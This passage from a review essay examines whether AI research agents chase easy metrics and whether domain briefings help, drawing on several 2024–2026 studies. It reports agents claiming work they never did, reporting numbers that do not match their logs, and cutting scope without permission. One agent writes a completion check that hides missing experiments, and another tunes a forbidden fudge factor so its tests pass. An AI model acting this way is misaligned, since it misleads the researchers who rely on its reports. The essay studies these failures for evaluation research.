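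| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent |
| Instruction drift | Both agents ignored rules about how long to explore and exceeded the page limit |

Poor judgement is the most relevant of these problems to metric fixation, because an agent that can't tell which results matter might settle for whatever is easy to measure. Yet these agents often detected that something was wrong. In about fifteen rounds of review, the helper agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed those objections among minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The helper may not have been a discerning reviewer, though, since a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right about these two.

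### Would a stricter scaffold help?

Some of these faults look easy to prevent with a program that rejects papers over the page limit, or one that stops an agent from writing until it has spent enough time exploring. The team's scaffold required 48 hours of exploration, but a helper agent could waive the requirement. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours.

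When Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators in advance whether a stronger scaffold could fix a failure, three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. OpenClaw also had a bug that forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its context at each restart. The team doubts this mattered, because the two runs failed in similar ways despite the difference in restarts, but two runs are weak evidence.

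As a check, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped with money and time left, a program restarted it and gave it a new review of its draft. This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for a larger experiment or for writing. It did find and use a dataset with a real change in it, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new.

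The stricter loop therefore stopped the agent from finishing early, but it didn't lead to a good paper. The team changed the model and the scaffold together and gives no review scores for this run, so it can't show what either change did alone. The team also spent less time refining this scaffold than the first one. They had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the original scaffold after some pilot runs, but it made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't address the main problems.

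### Follow-ups to fifteen laboratory papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more agents on more projects. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and stated what each follow-up had to achieve. Nine agents received all of these requirements, along with the original papers, code and data. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them up to five times if their work was unfinished.

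An AI judge running on GPT-6 Astra checked each of the 135 resulting papers, along with its code and logs, against the conditions. Some conditions concerned integrity, such as requiring every number in the paper to match the logs. Others concerned whether the submission was complete and met the scientist's goals. No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed at least one integrity condition. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed.

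| Base model | Met every integrity condition | Met at least 90% of integrity conditions | Met at least 90% of the scientist's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most common integrity faults were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers inconsistent with the records (85) and claims of work that the agent had not done (68). A careless mistake could count as a failure, so the agents did not necessarily lie in all 114 papers that failed. But even by the 90% standard, six of the nine agents failed on every paper.

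The judge graded papers by several models, including its own base model, which ranked first. Lee and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with scientists' opinions, but only on papers by three other models, so the comparison can't rule out favouritism. In that comparison, the judge was better at telling whether an agent had done what the scientist asked than whether the result was good science. It agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments about whether a paper had achieved its goal. The conditions covered 75% of the scientists' 73 criticisms about scientific quality and impact, and the judge agreed with 64% of those.

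### An easier number than the one requested

About half of the follow-ups had no single metric to improve. In one, the agent had to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm could tolerate before its results became useless. It had to decide which experiment would answer the question, though the conditions it was given listed what the scientist would look for. So when an agent missed a goal, the reason can't be that it hadn't been told what mattered.

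Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 runs. In 58, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or went ahead anyway. In 21, it reduced the work without permission by running fewer experiments, making an easier comparison or narrowing the objective. This last group would include any agent that swapped the requested number for an easier one, but the count doesn't separate such agents from those that reduced the work in other ways.

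In one of the two cases the paper illustrates in detail, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion check using the program's list instead of the original plan. The check showed 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

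In the other project, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on one split of the data but did worse than the baseline when fitted to the full dataset. It also missed its target for learning from little data, and did worse on all three materials used to test whether the method transferred. The agent acknowledged these results and made them the focus of its paper, rather than chasing the easier number by reporting only the favourable comparison. Lee and colleagues fault its decision to stop improving the method.

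Agents might be more willing to rethink weak work if different agents proposed and evaluated claims. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a laboratory that separated these roles in an effort to stop an agent from reinforcing its own mistakes. Agents could revise a rejected proposal in response to criticism, and reconsider an experiment that couldn't distinguish their theory from other explanations. But the chance to start again may not be enough, since the agents in the shadow evaluations could have asked a helper to start afresh and rarely did.

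### Research tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests models on its own staff's work. In its October 2026 evaluation, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the output against a list of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to the model. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

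In one of its mistakes, GPT-6 Astra clearly misread a number. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone experienced with such experiments would probably have checked the limit first, but even without that experience, the agent had the information it needed to explain the failures, because it had set the limit itself.

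The models were better at suggesting research directions than at turning them into experiments someone could carry out. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks that models can already do makes the average a poor measure of how much of Epoch's work they can do.

A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again found that none of six models met the standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability, so even a top score on that index doesn't mean a model can do this work to Epoch's standard.

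### Agents that corrected themselves

A study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, which Maier (2026) summarises in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, gives a more favourable picture. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that posted studies to a shared server, discussed them and reviewed one another's work. People supplied the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

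In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publishing, some within hours of announcing a result. They made 32 corrections in all, a count that covers only this laboratory. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. The agents were evidently willing to publish unimpressive numbers, and it may have helped that negative results earned as much credit as positive ones.

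Another agent withdrew a paper after finding that test answers had leaked into its experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant. The agent found the problem itself, but it was looking in response to a warning that an agent acting as a journal editor had just given others about similar faults.

In some controlled trials within the study, agents converged on an early leader's approach and explored less when they could see one another's scores. This was the study's closest example of chasing a number, but it doesn't show that the agents misunderstood the score, since they may have been sensibly copying an approach that seemed to work.

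Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) calls the agents' research rigorous but says they still needed human guidance. Two Gemini models, not experts, produced the ratings behind this comparison. On a ten-point scale, they rated 202 agent papers about two points higher than matched human papers for rigour but 0.39 points lower for novelty. The advantage came entirely from the first laboratory. All 21 AI judges that the study tested on text alone failed a basic check using scrambled words, which is a reason to distrust such ratings.

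*ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) reports that AI reviewers also gave another system's papers higher average ratings than human-authored papers. That result is weak evidence of what experts would think, because in the shadow evaluations one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the original authors later rejected.

### Effort, honesty, creativity and understanding

Lack of effort probably explains only part of the low grades. The two Opus agents stopped with credit left, but GPT-5.6 Sol used all of its credit and still wrote a weak paper. Lee and colleagues found that, among papers by the same agent, those that took longer did not meet more of the conditions on average. But harder problems may take longer, which could hide some benefit from extra work.

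Honesty seems to depend on more than the base model. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*, and in nine of them it claimed work it had not done. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found no such misrepresentation in the same model's final papers. Helper agents had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. The two teams also checked for different things, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference. Claiming to have run a skipped experiment is also a different failure from misunderstanding the field's metrics.

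Agents can also lack ideas when someone else chooses the metric. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains. The agents knew which metric to improve, so they didn't fall short by choosing the wrong one.

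The 936-agent study shows a similar weakness in research on continual learning, or teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Maier reports that 90% of 166 human papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. In addition, 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11% of the agent studies. The comparison favors the human papers, which had all been good enough for major conferences. The baseline result also fits badly with the idea that agents chase headline numbers more than people do, since papers would advertise beating the strongest baseline.

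Some errors do look like misunderstandings, but not always of a particular field. Among 552 abstracts in the same study that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect, which is a general statistical mistake. In another case, limits on agents' access to a model caused thousands of errors, and the agents plotted these as a "collapse" of self-improvement because they hadn't checked how the experiment had run. GPT-6 Astra misread its own text limit in a similar way.

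The Personas agent's word count is more likely to reflect a gap in domain background, because a specialist in measuring personality would probably have seen why it was circular. But the agent's helper had raised a good objection in its last review, asking how a fixed list of words could measure verbosity and not just topic, and the agent submitted the paper anyway.

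## Experiments on giving agents background knowledge first

A briefing from a specialist might have stopped the Personas agent from relying on a circular word count. Researchers have tested whether such briefings work by giving them to some agents and withholding them from others. The briefings included knowledge written by experts, papers to read and notes the agent wrote for itself. Most of these experiments measured whether agents passed tests or raised an assigned metric, so they provide little evidence about which metric an agent would choose. The evidence on supervision by a specialist is a single case study.

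### Knowledge that experts supply

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *ScienceAgentBench*, using 102 programming tasks from 44 published papers in biology, chemistry, geography and psychology. For each task, specialists wrote up to three pieces of advice, such as an explanation of a term, a formula or an example of how to use a software tool. Agents tried each task three times, and the best attempt counted.

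The advice made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its best scaffold, solved 32.4% of the tasks without the advice and 34.3% with it, a gain of two tasks. The success rate rose in ten of the 17 combinations of model and scaffold and fell in seven. In 14 of the 17, fewer programs ran without errors when the agent had the advice. Chen and colleagues found that the advice often recommended specialist software that the models then used wrongly. Without the advice, the models kept to common tools, or wrote programs that ran but produced something useless, such as an empty figure. Those models are two years old, and current ones probably cope better with unfamiliar software.

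Even a large gain would have revealed little about how agents choose metrics. In one task, agents had to predict whether drugs were toxic. The specialists' advice covered the dataset and how to represent a molecule. The people who set the task had already decided that a program would pass if its model reached an AUROC of 0.77.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. It tested skills, which are folders of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and reference files. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and scaffold, skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The pass rate rose most on the 14 natural science tasks, from 42.0% to 70.8%, while mathematics gained 9.7 points. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures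 that a model's training data rarely covers.

The average gain is probably higher than it would be on ordinary work, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They forbade skills that contained the answer to a particular task, but some of the most helpful skills described the exact file format that the automatic test would check. An agent can use that information to pass without understanding the science any better. No agents received irrelevant text of the same length, so the experiment can't separate the value of the content from the effect of a longer prompt.

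Short skills worked better than long ones. Agents gained 19.0 and 21.5 points with skills in the two shorter categories but only 0.7 with the longest, though only five tasks had skills that long. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills than without them. Li and colleagues compared traces from such tasks and found that the skill typically gave one correct but laborious procedure and no guidance on when to use a simpler one. A briefing that recommended AUROC but left out when it is misleading would have the same fault.

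An agent also has to load the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports tests on the same benchmark. Pass rates were highest when the instructions forced agents to load the human-written skills, lower when agents could decide whether to load them, and lower still when irrelevant skills were included with the useful ones.

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) removed background information instead of adding it. Agents normally received descriptions of the databases and hints about faults that the researchers had put into the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 48% of the time with both, 50% without the hints and 43% with neither. With neither, it made about 38 tool calls per attempt instead of 30, so it partly made up for the missing background by exploring the data.

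Background knowledge has helped most when it addressed the exact decision an agent was getting wrong. The newer models Zhang and Coston tested almost always wrote suitable code once the prompt explained the problem in plain language, and Eulig's agents used the right measure of early light once they had its formula. Eulig's result comes closest to showing that background improves the choice of a measure, but the instructions practically named the measure, so the agents didn't have to apply a general principle to a new case. Amazon's book-sorting agent was told why each metric mattered but never questioned the main one.

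### Literature that the agent reads first

If experts haven't written a briefing, an agent could read the field's papers. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, tested how much this helps with prediction problems from scientific papers. They asked Claude Opus 5 to build a reasonable model for each problem and compared it with the paper's own deep-learning model:

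strength = (agent's score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score).

The trivial score comes from a rule such as always predicting the average. A strength of 0 means the agent's model was no better than that rule, and 1 means it matched the published model. On nine problems, Ellington and colleagues varied what the agent received.

| What the agent received | Median strength |
|---|---|
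| Full paper and all the data | 0.88 |
| Abstract and all the data | 0.83 |
| All the data but no text from the paper | 0.82 |
| A tenth of the training data | 0.62 |
| No training data | 0.17 |

The differences between the first three rows were not statistically significant. Nine problems are too few to rule out a modest benefit from reading, and Opus 5 may have known some of the papers from its training. Still, the full paper described a method that had worked on the same data, which is more help than an agent starting new research could expect. Each problem came with an assigned metric, so the experiment measured how much reading helps an agent raise a number someone else chose.

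A model can score lower after a single literature search than it does from memory. *MagTrace* (2026) tested agents on the magnetic order of materials, where the literature changes over time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.805 from memory, 0.710 after one search, and 0.831 as a full agent that could keep searching the literature. The full agent had a clear lead over the single search for all four models tested, but a clear lead over memory only for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, not for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. One search may have turned up an outdated or incomplete account, which the model used instead of a better answer it already had.

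Reading could matter more for details that a model can't supply from memory. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that models seldom have precise information about how a past experiment selected its events or estimated its errors. Its agents could search the literature when analysing data from one detector, ALEPH, but not when analysing data from two others. The detectors and analyses also differed, so the results can't show how much the literature contributed.

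### Notes that the agent writes for itself

A base model that already knows a field might only need to write down what it knows before starting. Li and colleagues tested this by asking an agent to write skills for each task without solving it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote itself | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
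| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. Other results on the benchmark show smaller losses. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of 1.3 points for an earlier version, and *Skill∞* (2026) found a loss of 2.6.

The content of the notes explains only part of this. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini traces that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never mentioned the notes. In some Claude Code runs, the two sessions shared one trial, and writing the notes took effort away from the task.

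When agents did use their notes, they sometimes inherited a mistake. In a task on measuring vital signs by radar, the human-written skill included several checks, one of which compared the answer with a second method. The agent's own version had a single script with limits too loose to catch an implausible result. This resembles the failure to question a metric, because the notes explained how to get a number but not how to tell when it was wrong.

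An automated method could also write the briefing. In the *Skill∞* experiments, automatically optimised skills reached a pass rate of 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-written ones. The method needs a reliable measure of success to optimise against. If researchers used it to write a briefing on medical prediction and measured success by AUROC, the briefing would probably teach agents to raise AUROC.

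### Supervision by a specialist

A supervisor can wait to see where an agent goes wrong before deciding what to explain. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes one such project, which had no unsupervised agent for comparison. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code for 12 working days as it wrote a program to predict how galaxies cluster. The agent could test its output against an established program. It solved ten of the 15 documented problems alone, and Nguyen's observations helped it solve two more faster. The other three needed a physicist's judgement.

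The longest delay involved a pattern that sound waves in the early universe left in the positions of galaxies. The motions of matter blur this pattern differently along our line of sight than across it. The agent had chosen a design that assumed equal blurring in every direction. It spent 33 of the project's 57 sessions adjusting coefficients within that design, while errors in the affected results stayed between 8% and 86%.

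Nguyen told the agent that its design might be wrong and asked it to reconsider, without mentioning any physics. The agent defended the design and kept adjusting coefficients. Nguyen then explained that the blurring depends on direction and proposed a new way to organise the calculation. The agent rebuilt the program in one session, and the errors fell to about 1–2%. The agent had already found the part of the established program that dealt with direction, but had not realised that it needed this part to fix its failing tests.

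To fix the remaining errors, the agent then searched for a multiplier that would make every test pass, and settled on 0.27. The number had no basis in the theory. It worked for the one set of cosmological values used in those tests and would have given wrong predictions for others. Nguyen's instructions had forbidden fudge factors from the beginning, but the agent treated the multiplier as an ordinary adjustable part of a formula. When Nguyen asked what the multiplier meant physically, the agent confirmed that there was no derivation for it. The correct formula took three lines of code and needed no tuned number.

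This case is a good example of an agent relying on a score that had stopped measuring what mattered, and of a specific question working where a general rule had failed. It is weaker evidence that the physics concept alone made the difference, because Nguyen supplied the concept and the new design together, after dozens of unsuccessful sessions, and nobody gave another agent the same concept at the start. The record of who proposed each fix also relies partly on Nguyen's memory. Since Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, the case doesn't show how often a specialist's advice would have misled it.

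### Is knowledge what agents lack?

Supplying facts won't help much if agents fail because they reason badly. Ríos-García and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations statistically. For each of their eight domains, they wrote some questions that tested facts and others that tested the kinds of inference the tasks required. They then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a respondent's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time:

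probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1 and ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73%. Fitting this formula separately to the two sets of questions gave each model a knowledge score and a reasoning score in every domain.

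A second statistical model used these scores to predict how often agents succeeded at the full tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation the model explained, and the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%. The scaffold accounted for 1.5% and the length of the tool descriptions for 0.1%. The remaining factors, including knowledge, accounted for at most 26.9%.

These shares suggest that bad reasoning is the main problem, but they come from only three base models. If the best reasoner also succeeded for other reasons, such as better coding, the analysis could have counted those as reasoning ability. The reasoning questions were also specific to each domain, so answering them may have required some domain knowledge. Two of the three models lacked the knowledge needed to plan chemical syntheses or interpret spectra.

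The result for tool descriptions is more direct, because Ríos-García and colleagues deliberately varied the length of the descriptions. The longest version explained each tool's limitations and when it produced errors, but agents did hardly any better with it. Tool documentation is narrower than domain background, but it gives the same kind of warning that one would want an agent to read about a metric.

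Specialist knowledge might help agents much more in biology than in general data analysis. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 bioinformatics questions, of which the best model answered 43.3% correctly. They read 50 failed runs from each of four models and attributed 85% to 96% of them to problems with the domain, which included misusing specialist software as well as misunderstanding concepts. On general data analysis, agents failed mostly because of statistics or planning. Nie and colleagues did not test whether a briefing would prevent either kind of domain problem.

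In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of a solution. They ran each task 15 times and saved the traces. They then put the beginning of a saved trace, including the tool calls and results, into a new agent's history, so the agent carried on as if it had done the work itself.

In routine workflows, such as building a predictive model from a database, agents succeeded more often than usual when given just one or two steps from a successful run. Steps from failed runs made little difference there. When agents had to identify ions or molecules, or plan a synthesis, early steps from a successful run didn't help. They improved only when given all but one or two steps of the solution.

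The first steps of a routine workflow show an agent which procedure to follow, and it may have few hard decisions left. But when the task is to identify a molecule, the first steps give the agent measurements without explaining what they mean. When only one step is missing, the earlier steps may all but contain the answer, so the agent's success is weak evidence of its ability to use help.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that changes to the scaffold alone can't repair agents' reasoning. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because it gave agents partial solutions rather than an explanation of which evidence would distinguish one hypothesis from another. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* did provide such an explanation, and its agents could then find the decisive observation. The models given the partial solutions also date from 2024 and 2025.

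### How background could make conclusions worse

An agent that reads a field's papers to learn about the field's metrics will mostly see people using the best-known one. The papers also leave out much of what experienced researchers know about that metric's failures. Reading them could therefore strengthen the agent's tendency to chase the metric, which the reading was meant to correct, but no experiment has tested this for metrics.

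The indirect evidence is mixed. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared systems that proposed research ideas from a few starting papers. The one system that couldn't search for more literature stayed closest to those papers, which suggests that reading broadened the others' ideas. The effect was too small to change the overall pattern, and the systems differed in other ways. However, access to a related paper may have caused one of Claude Opus 5.5's mistakes in theoretical physics.

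Background can also lead an agent to answer from what it knows instead of looking at the data. Nie and colleagues gave models questions from three data-analysis benchmarks but withheld the data files. Average accuracy dropped by only 40.5% on QRData and 44.4% on DiscoveryBench, compared with 86.8% on DAEval. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since QRData includes multiple-choice questions. Nie and colleagues removed every question that at least three of five models could answer without the files from their own version of the benchmarks.

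Agents can rely on prior knowledge even when they have the data. In the single-cell biology experiments in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Claude agents answered 95% of questions correctly with the data and 83% without. When the researchers edited the data to support a different answer, the agents followed the new evidence in only 61% of runs. A biologist might also distrust data that contradict established biology, but in most of the runs where the agents kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

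On ten tasks about genes, the researchers replaced each gene's name with a meaningless code, so the agents could not recognise the gene but the data stayed intact. The share of runs that followed the edited evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Accuracy on the original data barely changed, while accuracy when the agents had no data fell from 87% to 27%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but their knowledge of the genes had been interfering with their analysis. More capable models did not follow the edited evidence more often, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the least accurate model, did so most often.

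A briefing could have a similar effect if it told an agent what result to expect. A briefing that explained how to check whether a metric suits the problem would be safer, because the agent would still have to look at the data to do the check.

### A direct test

To test the claim about metrics, researchers would need a field with a famous metric that sometimes misleads, and agents free to choose what to measure. Suppose a clinic can follow up only 100 of 10,000 patients and must choose between two predictive models. Researchers could simulate records in which model A has an AUROC of 0.90 but only 20 of its 100 highest-scoring patients are ill, while model B has an AUROC of 0.87 and 40 of its top 100 are ill. The clinic should choose B, but an agent that compared AUROC would recommend A. The instructions would state the clinic's limit without naming a metric, and because the data are new,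 no agent could remember the answer.

Researchers could then assign agents at random to four groups:

| What the agent receives | Why the group is needed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | Shows how often agents misuse AUROC without help |
| An explanation of what AUROC measures, why the field uses it and where it fails | Tests the effect of domain background |
| Equally long text about the disease, with nothing about metrics | Shows whether any extra text has the same effect |
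| A general reminder to check that the measure suits the purpose | Shows whether agents need knowledge or only a prompt to use it |

The explanation must not name the best measure for this clinic, or the test would only show that agents follow instructions. Researchers should also include a version of the problem in which the better model has the higher AUROC, since an agent that had merely learned to avoid AUROC might do worse there. After a run in the first group, they could ask the agent when AUROC is misleading. If the agent ignored AUROC's limits in its work but then explained them correctly, lack of knowledge probably didn't cause the mistake.

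Specialists who didn't know which group the agent was in would judge whether the evidence in each report answered the clinic's question. Phrases copied from the briefing would reveal the group, so somebody would have to remove them first. A program could separately record whether the agent recommended the right model. Neither measure would depend on AUROC.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If misuse falls from a rate of p₁ to p₂, and p is the average of the two, each group needs about

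n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% takes about 97 runs per group, while a fall from 60% to 50% takes nearly 390. Four groups of 97 would produce 388 reports. If two specialists each spent half an hour on every report, the grading would take 388 hours of work.

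The runs would have to be independent, so agents couldn't share notes, and each should receive freshly simulated data. Even hundreds of runs on medical prediction would show only whether the explanation works in that field. To learn whether background helps across science, researchers would have to repeat the comparison in several fields and count each field as one observation. If misuse fell in nine of ten fields, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If it fell in eight, the probability would be 11%, no matter how many agents they ran in each field.
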